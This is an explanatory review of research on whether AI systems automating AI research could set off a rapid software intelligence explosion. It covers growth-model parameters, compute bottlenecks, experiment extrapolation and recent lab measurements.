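Once AI can do AI research, a developer could have a million researchers almost as soon as it had one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, asks how much faster a million would make progress than one.

Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, assign them, and combine the results. If two teams design the same algorithm, the second copy adds nothing. By contrast, doubling everything a bakery uses produces at least twice as much bread, because the bakery can do the same thing twice.

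Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, which may be much less than two because researchers duplicate each other's work. These models imply that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them, and use the results to decide on further changes.

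Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for making them work in parallel. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, but its tools can coordinate only 10,000 of them. If it increases the number of researchers tenfold and improves the tools so that they can coordinate 20,000, useful effort only doubles. Systems that divide a project among AI agents, such as Anthropic's, are an early example of this technology.

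The pace of progress then depends on how fast the technology for coordinating researchers improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it falls behind but still improves faster than AI software as a whole, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves more slowly than AI software, full automation might raise the growth rate once, after which the rate would stay constant.

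AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, share code and notes immediately, and skip years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to train more varied AI researchers in future, but today's copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

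Some experiments also have to be run in sequence. If a discovery depends on ten experiments, each designed using the results of the last, and each takes a week, the discovery will take ten weeks however many researchers and chips the company has. More chips would let the company run many such sequences at once, and better researchers might need five experiments instead of ten. But each experiment would still take a week unless the chips were faster or the experiment was designed to run more quickly.

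This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer the speed of progress directly from a millionfold increase in the number of AI researchers. But hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling, so we don't know how low it is. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. If 10,000 agents got little further in a week than 1,000, the ceiling would be low enough to matter soon. Better coordination tools might then raise it, so researchers would have to repeat the test.

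### How fast could a takeoff still be?

Delays slow some routes to superintelligence much more than others. A takeoff that needs ten times as many chips as the world now makes would take years, because it needs new factories. One that needs a single company to have ten times as many chips as it has now could happen within months, if the company could persuade or pay others to give up theirs. A takeoff driven by software has to wait only for its own experiments and training runs, not for more chips.

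Suppose that going from human level to superintelligence takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, all of it from better software. Nobody knows the real figure, but the time needed is easy to calculate for rounds of different lengths:

| Gain per round | Three-month rounds | One-month rounds | One-week rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30 months | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
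| 32-fold | 6 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |

If each round of self-improvement takes at least three months, a takeoff can't happen in days or weeks unless a single round is enough to reach superintelligence. It could still happen in six or nine months, which is too short for most governments to pass a law. A takeoff could also be dangerous without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, at a constant rate, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

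The larger gains in the table are well outside past experience. If software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. Achieving that in every three-month round would mean improving software more than eight times as fast as people do now, with roughly the same chips. Chip manufacturing lead times would not prevent this, but a shortage of good ideas or of compute for experiments might.

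## If AI did the research, would software progress accelerate on the same hardware?

When an AI that does research makes its own software more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of it. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of copies grows faster than the work needed for each gain.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the example of an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs is growing.

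Now suppose each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would take eight months in total. If each doubling took twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take the same time, because the workforce doubles too.

### The growth model

Most researchers express this with an equation from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

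dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, for example how much work it does with a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. (A constant in front of the right-hand side sets the units.)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

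When AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates as the software improves. This condition is usually written r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

More intuitively, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. In Eth and Davidson's examples, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples while software efficiency doubles, and about 1.7 if the number of papers grows by only half.

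Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation when E is proportional to A. Both λ/β and Ord's r have their threshold at 1, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. For example, with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

This model predicts infinite growth if r stays above 1, but that prediction depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt were proportional to A log A, for example, software would improve faster than any exponential, but its level would still be finite on every date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite growth.

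### Measuring r from past research

The equation also applies to human researchers, whose number grows as companies and universities hire more of them. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to the textbook algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey. The median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year on very large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. This makes r about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

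*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more careful estimates for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The table shows two of them alongside Epoch AI's estimates for three older kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
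| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – |

The widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71, is for the third field, reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Chess has the lowest estimate and the best data on progress, because ratings show how much programs improved each year. For each of the AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady. This is a reason to be cautious about the higher estimates, though chess programs are a poor model for general AI.

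Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. Modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. This idea owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI, whose staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after 2022 and whose compute grew about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They estimated that software had improved threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would reduce the estimated growth in effort and raise r, perhaps to well above 1.

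The speed of software progress is even more uncertain than the growth in effort. Tadepalli measures effort by the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On that measure, r is above 1 only if software improves by more than 2.4-fold a year, and the published estimates fall on both sides of this figure:

| Yearly improvement in software | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
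| 2.1-fold | 0.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 |

The 2.1-fold figure comes from the MIT experiments on transformers and covers an earlier period than the staff numbers, so the two don't quite match. Tadepalli's own pooled estimate is 2.5-fold. Tadepalli's simulations combine the uncertainty in this rate and five other quantities. A software intelligence explosion happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest software progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other quantities together.

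### Did growing compute inflate r?

All of these estimates come from years when researchers' compute was growing. If some of the software progress came from that growth, because it allowed more experiments and made methods such as the transformer worthwhile, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Each increase in compute may have made some new discoveries easy, and these would stop coming if compute stopped growing.

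To calculate how much difference the experiments could make, Ho and Whitfill estimated, mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. They assumed that it contributes in the same proportion to research effort. If compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers increases effort by only 26 percent. This divides r by three, to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for computer vision. Progress would slow down in all three fields.

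Eth and Davidson first raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the measurements leave out most improvements made after pretraining and many new abilities. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Their correction is smaller because they expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment and to switch to methods that need less compute. More efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size.

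The published values of 1.2 to 1.9 shouldn't be applied directly to a fixed stock of hardware. The right correction depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which is still an open question. A value near 1 seems a better guess, but the true value could be well above or below that.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress would accelerate if r were as high as the published estimates. It averages Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

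λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as a doubling takes today. The table compares this case with one where λ is the same but β is 1.75, so r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 27 percent longer than the one before.

| Doubling | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Total months | Months it takes if r = 0.8 | Total months |
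|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 11 | 7.3 | 18 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 39 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16 | 19.3 | 73 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 31.3 | 129 |

If r is 1.39, software becomes 512 times as efficient in about 17 months, and by then it is improving more than ten times as fast as today. If r is 0.8, the same 512-fold gain takes almost 11 years.

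λ is the weakest number in this calculation. If researchers never got in each other's way, λ would be 1, and twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. With a λ of 1.40, twice as many make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say their data cannot determine λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is about right. If both are half as large, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, and progress takes 32 months to become ten times as fast. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ has a large effect on how quickly.

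The first doubling, on the other hand, may be too slow, because Chan and colleagues start at today's pace even though automation would greatly increase the number of researchers. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI models doing research tasks have used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person a day. If future AI researchers matched human experts while using tokens at that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

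Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the 17 months in the table would become less than four. With the same start but r at 0.8, progress would slow throughout, with software improving about 64-fold in the first year, fivefold in the second and threefold in the third. A takeoff could therefore be fast even if r is below 1, provided that automation brings a large enough jump in research effort at the start.

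### A forecast with a ceiling

Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined the initial jump, the value of r and the limits of software in a single forecast, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's compute stays fixed and no one pauses the research for safety or legal reasons. They ran many simulations with different values for the main quantities:

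| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Improvement possible before software reaches its limits | 10^6-fold | 10^11-fold | 10^16-fold |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would do so within four months. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress within one year at about 20 percent.

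These are years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, assuming that half of that progress has come from software. Software alone would therefore have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to equal three years of overall progress. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that increase were enough to go from human level to superintelligence, the forecast would imply a substantial chance of a hard takeoff.

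The initial speedup matters more to the result than the attention paid to r suggests. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. With the median values, progress at first accelerates only slightly, as each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the one before. The eightfold speedup is an informed guess. Five AI researchers gave estimates from twofold to 20-fold for how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a median below most of their own estimates for software, which ranged from about 10-fold to 28-fold.

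The acceleration can't last forever, because hardware limits what software can do. No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. To estimate how far away the limits are, Davidson and Houlden compared AI with the brain. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28 operations, around 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They also expect that software could do much better than the brain, because people learn from little data for the number of connections they have and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work.

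These comparisons are highly speculative. A 10^11-fold improvement would be far larger than any in the history of AI software, and nobody knows whether a method that much better than the brain exists. But the acceleration would probably end long before software reached its limits. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves. If it starts at 1.2 and reaches zero after a 10^11-fold improvement, it drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement. After that, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

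Other limits could come sooner. If each generation of AI takes some minimum time, the doublings can't keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues add that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data where computers can check the answers, which may include much of AI research. In fields such as biology, it might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

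### More copies or better researchers?

The growth model treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Ord points out that this describes an "efficiency explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the number of researchers grows but they don't necessarily get smarter. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly points out that, under the model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

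Ord thinks this suggests that the model underestimates how much progress is possible, because an AI could work on making itself smarter whenever that brought more progress than making itself cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden try to account for this by estimating, from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a smarter AI is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. This adjustment doubles their median estimate of r from about 0.6 to 1.2, so their expectation that progress will accelerate depends on it.

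It is a weak foundation, because nobody has data on researchers who are smarter than any human. Such researchers might find important ideas that no number of people would have found, which would make r higher. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring intelligence directly could give a lower r.

Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too few AI researchers to keep progress accelerating.

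Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes about half the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling allows AI to do about 60 percent of the work it couldn't do before. Part of this growth came from more training compute, so Tadepalli credited only 46 percent of it to software.

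The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1. Both were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. According to these estimates, AI is learning to do new research tasks quickly enough, and the more likely obstacle is that the number of AI systems doing research will grow too slowly.

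This is a good answer to the objection that copies are not enough, but it depends on how well METR's tasks represent research. Those tasks are well-defined problems that a person can finish in a known time. Choosing which problem to work on is harder to time and to score, and an AI could succeed at ever longer tasks without getting much better at choosing problems. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would probably lower the 49 percent.

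### When AI also improves the chips

In practice, a company's hardware would not stay fixed while its software improved. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Better software provides more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to work on software. AI also increases economic output, and some of the extra income pays for more research.

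The software and hardware loops can be stronger together than separately. Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the number of AI researchers depends equally on the efficiency of each. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for chips, progress in either field alone would slow down. But when the total amount of research doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.8 times and hardware efficiency 0.3 times, so the AI workforce doubles 1.1 times. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but the workforce has more than doubled, so progress accelerates.

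In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. They also find that tasks AI can't yet do don't necessarily prevent this, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

The returns to hardware research seem high. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that each time cumulative research spending doubled, the cost of computing power halved five to seven times, though they think this may be too high. New chips could therefore speed up software progress that had begun to slow, but only after their usual lead time.

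## Does finding better software require ever more computing power?

New chips take years to arrive, and until then even a million AI researchers would have to share the chips their company already owns. They need those chips to test ideas, usually by training one model with a change and another without it, then comparing the two. More researchers can produce more ideas, but every test still takes computation.

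A larger workforce might get more out of each experiment by planning it better or stopping it as soon as the result is clear. Sceptics reply that once every experiment is as well planned as it can be, extra researchers add nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

### How far can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments. Economists often use a formula like this one, in which research output R depends on labour L and compute K:

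R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give labour and compute equal weight. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L).

Suppose a company starts with one unit each of labour and compute, so R is 1, and then increases labour a hundredfold without adding compute. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. If σ is 1, output rises to √100, or 10. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

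| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

Economists call labour and compute complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, a company that adds researchers without adding compute can raise output only up to a limit.

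The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a value like this would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that such a value would let AI software improve at most about six times as fast as today. Estimates of σ from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between roughly twofold and 100-fold.

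Even a high ceiling may not allow much progress. Suppose σ is 0.83, which puts the ceiling at 32, and labour is unlimited from the first day. Software efficiency, which had been tripling every year, then starts to grow 32 times as fast. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1, the growth rate halves with every doubling of efficiency. Software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 11 months, but by then progress is back to its old pace, and a thousandfold gain takes 28 years. If β is 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes only 21 months.

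### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) were the first to try to measure σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, training compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They then looked at how the companies responded as labour became more expensive relative to compute. If the relative price of labour doubles, σ is 2 for a company that responds by using four times as much compute per employee, and 0.5 for one that uses only 1.4 times as much. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 in a simulation), so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

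Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the size of the experiments matters. A company may have to test its ideas on models nearly as large as the largest ones, which have grown very quickly. If so, researchers need enough of these near-frontier experiments, and a given amount of compute allows fewer of them as models grow. In this version, their estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 in a simulation). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace experiments at all.

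The two versions disagree because the price of computation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labour's share of research spending fell over the same years. If the price of computation is the right measure, companies were replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper. If the price of an experiment is the right measure, companies kept paying for experiments as they got more expensive because labour was a poor replacement.

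The conditions for a software intelligence explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, about 3 if compute makes up two thirds of research spending. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

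They repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The table gives standard errors after the ± signs.

| Version of the analysis | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 ± 0.34 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 ± 0.67 | −0.77 ± 0.46 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 ± 0.45 | −0.13 ± 0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 ± 0.56 | −0.01 ± 0.28 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 ± 0.10 | −0.13 ± 0.12 |

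Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. But the evidence that raw compute and labour are substitutes is weaker than the main estimate suggests. The estimate for recent years is less than one standard error above 1, and a different way of calculating prices puts σ slightly below 1. With σ at 0.89 there would be a ceiling, but at more than 300 times today's pace.

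The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make their estimate for such experiments badly wrong.

Later evidence suggests a very different division. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

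Using the wrong ratio doesn't bias σ if the true ratio stayed the same over the years. But Denain and Wu have figures for only one period at each company, so we don't know whether it did.

Their figures fit the objection, since companies would be unlikely to spend most of their research compute on experiments if clever researchers could do without them. Some savings are still possible, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. AI engineers could eliminate much of this waste, but that would be a one-time gain.

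### Do cheaper experiments help?

Davidson argues that a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments as software improves. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of the same ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. If labour and experiments double together, research output doubles whatever σ is, because neither becomes scarce relative to the other. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, as in the simple growth model.

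More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware only if researchers can keep testing their ideas on models of the same ability. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a year, each with 1 percent of the compute of its largest training run. After software doubles in efficiency, the largest run produces a better model. If the experiments have to use proportionally better models too, each still needs 1 percent of the compute, and the company can still run only 100. Whitfill and Wu likewise note that better software increases effective compute for research and for training in the same proportion.

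Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments can't have been essential so far, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth for the world's AI chips. At these rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run falls by about a third every year, yet software progress hasn't visibly slowed.

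The argument is weaker for the leading developers, which do most of the near-frontier research and have taken a growing share of the chips. If their research compute has grown as fast as the compute used in their training runs, they may be able to run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

### Do small experiments carry over to large models?

Researchers could avoid the problem if they could learn about large models from very small ones. If a test needs only a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run, a company can run a thousand times as many tests as it could at full scale. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that their experiments used an ever smaller fraction of the largest run's compute.

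Small experiments have misled developers before. Until 2022, developers made language models too large for their training text because they followed a rule from a 2020 study. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers later traced the study's error to methods that mainly distorted the results for small models.

Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for most such failures. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. The team trained language models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and tried to predict the performance of the larger ones from those with up to 34 million. They couldn't see any reliable pattern when they tested only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but their predictions were accurate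 with 256.

The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. But a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so that GPU could finish all 256 runs in less than 11 days. Few human teams search this thoroughly, while AI systems doing research could do so routinely, which is one practical way to substitute labour for compute.

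Lourie and colleagues still advise against relying on exact predictions for much larger models, because small errors compound. They recommend using small models to learn which design improves more as models grow. They used this approach to settle where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a manageable range. The field had once taken years to answer that question. However, their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they expect research on training data to need different techniques.

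Settings tuned on a small model can work well on a larger one. *μpscaling small models* (2026) reports that settings chosen on a narrow version of GPT-2 still worked in a version ten times as wide. This saves developers from tuning the large model, but it doesn't help them decide which of two new ideas will work better at that size.

The best training method for a small model may be the wrong choice for a larger one, even over a modest range of sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight methods for the later stages of training in about 240 runs, using models of four sizes with up to 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods changed with the size of the model, the task and how strictly the answers were scored. Some of the differences were too small to matter much. Variations in the loss function, the formula that training minimises, changed scores by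 about 1 percentage point, while the general type of training changed them by about 10.

Big improvements may be easier to recognise. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in very small training runs. But such runs would not reveal an idea that helps only above some large size.

The 2026 results suggest that small experiments can probably eliminate many bad ideas and reveal some good ones, but they don't establish that a company could do without large tests. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, though they think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation.

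### Smarter researchers and other industries

Davidson also objects to borrowing σ from other industries. In the usual data, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new mix of labour and machines. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

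These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but we can't derive a better estimate from them. Reorganising research also takes experiments, because the AI researchers would have to find out which new ways of working produce results.

The economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The best researchers choose better experiments, so they get more from the same chips. But if one experiment in ten currently teaches researchers something useful, knowing in advance which ones to run would make them at most ten times as productive. Beyond that, greater intelligence would help only if they invented more informative experiments.

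In principle, AIs doing research could work out the result of an experiment by reasoning instead of running it, so labour could fully replace compute. Davidson mentions this only as a toy example, and it would save no compute in practice because the AIs' reasoning also runs on chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

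Davidson's most important argument is that the economic estimates imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed of software progress. He doubts that the ceiling with unlimited superintelligent researchers is below ten times today's pace, and he finds even a ceiling below 30 times somewhat implausible. These researchers could run smaller tests, stop failures early, optimise every program and look for new approaches. If one approach needed too much compute, they could switch to another. He therefore expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1.

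He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurement, and accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling. Having several approaches also helps less if each soon runs out of easy gains.

Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. A thousandfold gain must be at least as likely. Whitfill has remained undecided since his work with Wu. In a note for METR (2026), he and Tom Cunningham wrote that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments.

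### How to measure σ directly

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and checking whether the methods they find in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. Because this is expensive with human teams, they suggest using AI agents. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

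Trammell's proposed test, in which ever larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, could also be run at several compute budgets. If 1,000 agents did little better than 100 on a small budget but much better on a large one, a lack of compute was holding them back. If 1,000 did little better than 100 at every budget, the likelier obstacle would be the difficulty of coordinating so many agents.

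The company would then have to try the best methods in a training run far larger than any the agents had used. If most of the gains disappeared, researchers probably need near-frontier experiments, and σ for raw compute would be a poor guide. If the gains survived, a shortage of chips would hinder a software explosion much less. Only a few companies have enough compute to do this last step at frontier scale, and results from today's agents may not hold for much smarter ones. But even a test at a hundredth of that scale would be better evidence than 27 observations from four companies.

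## Is AI already accelerating its own progress?

The experiments that could measure σ are still proposals, but AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their research is changing. These figures are easy to misread. AI could do most of a laboratory's work without speeding up progress much, if the work left to people takes most of the time. It could also speed up progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, because a one-time gain in speed fades as ideas get harder to find.

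### How much of the research does AI do?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Completing a piece of research is harder than writing the code for it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's research and development (R&D) that AI performs itself. Chan and colleagues report that the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

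Several of Anthropic's other figures rose just as steeply:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Claude's speed-up of a program that trains a small AI model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |

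A Claude model decided which coding tasks counted as successes, so the 76 percent is not independent evidence. The training program test is more objective because the new code must pass fixed checks and a clock measures its speed. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But the original program leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns that real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

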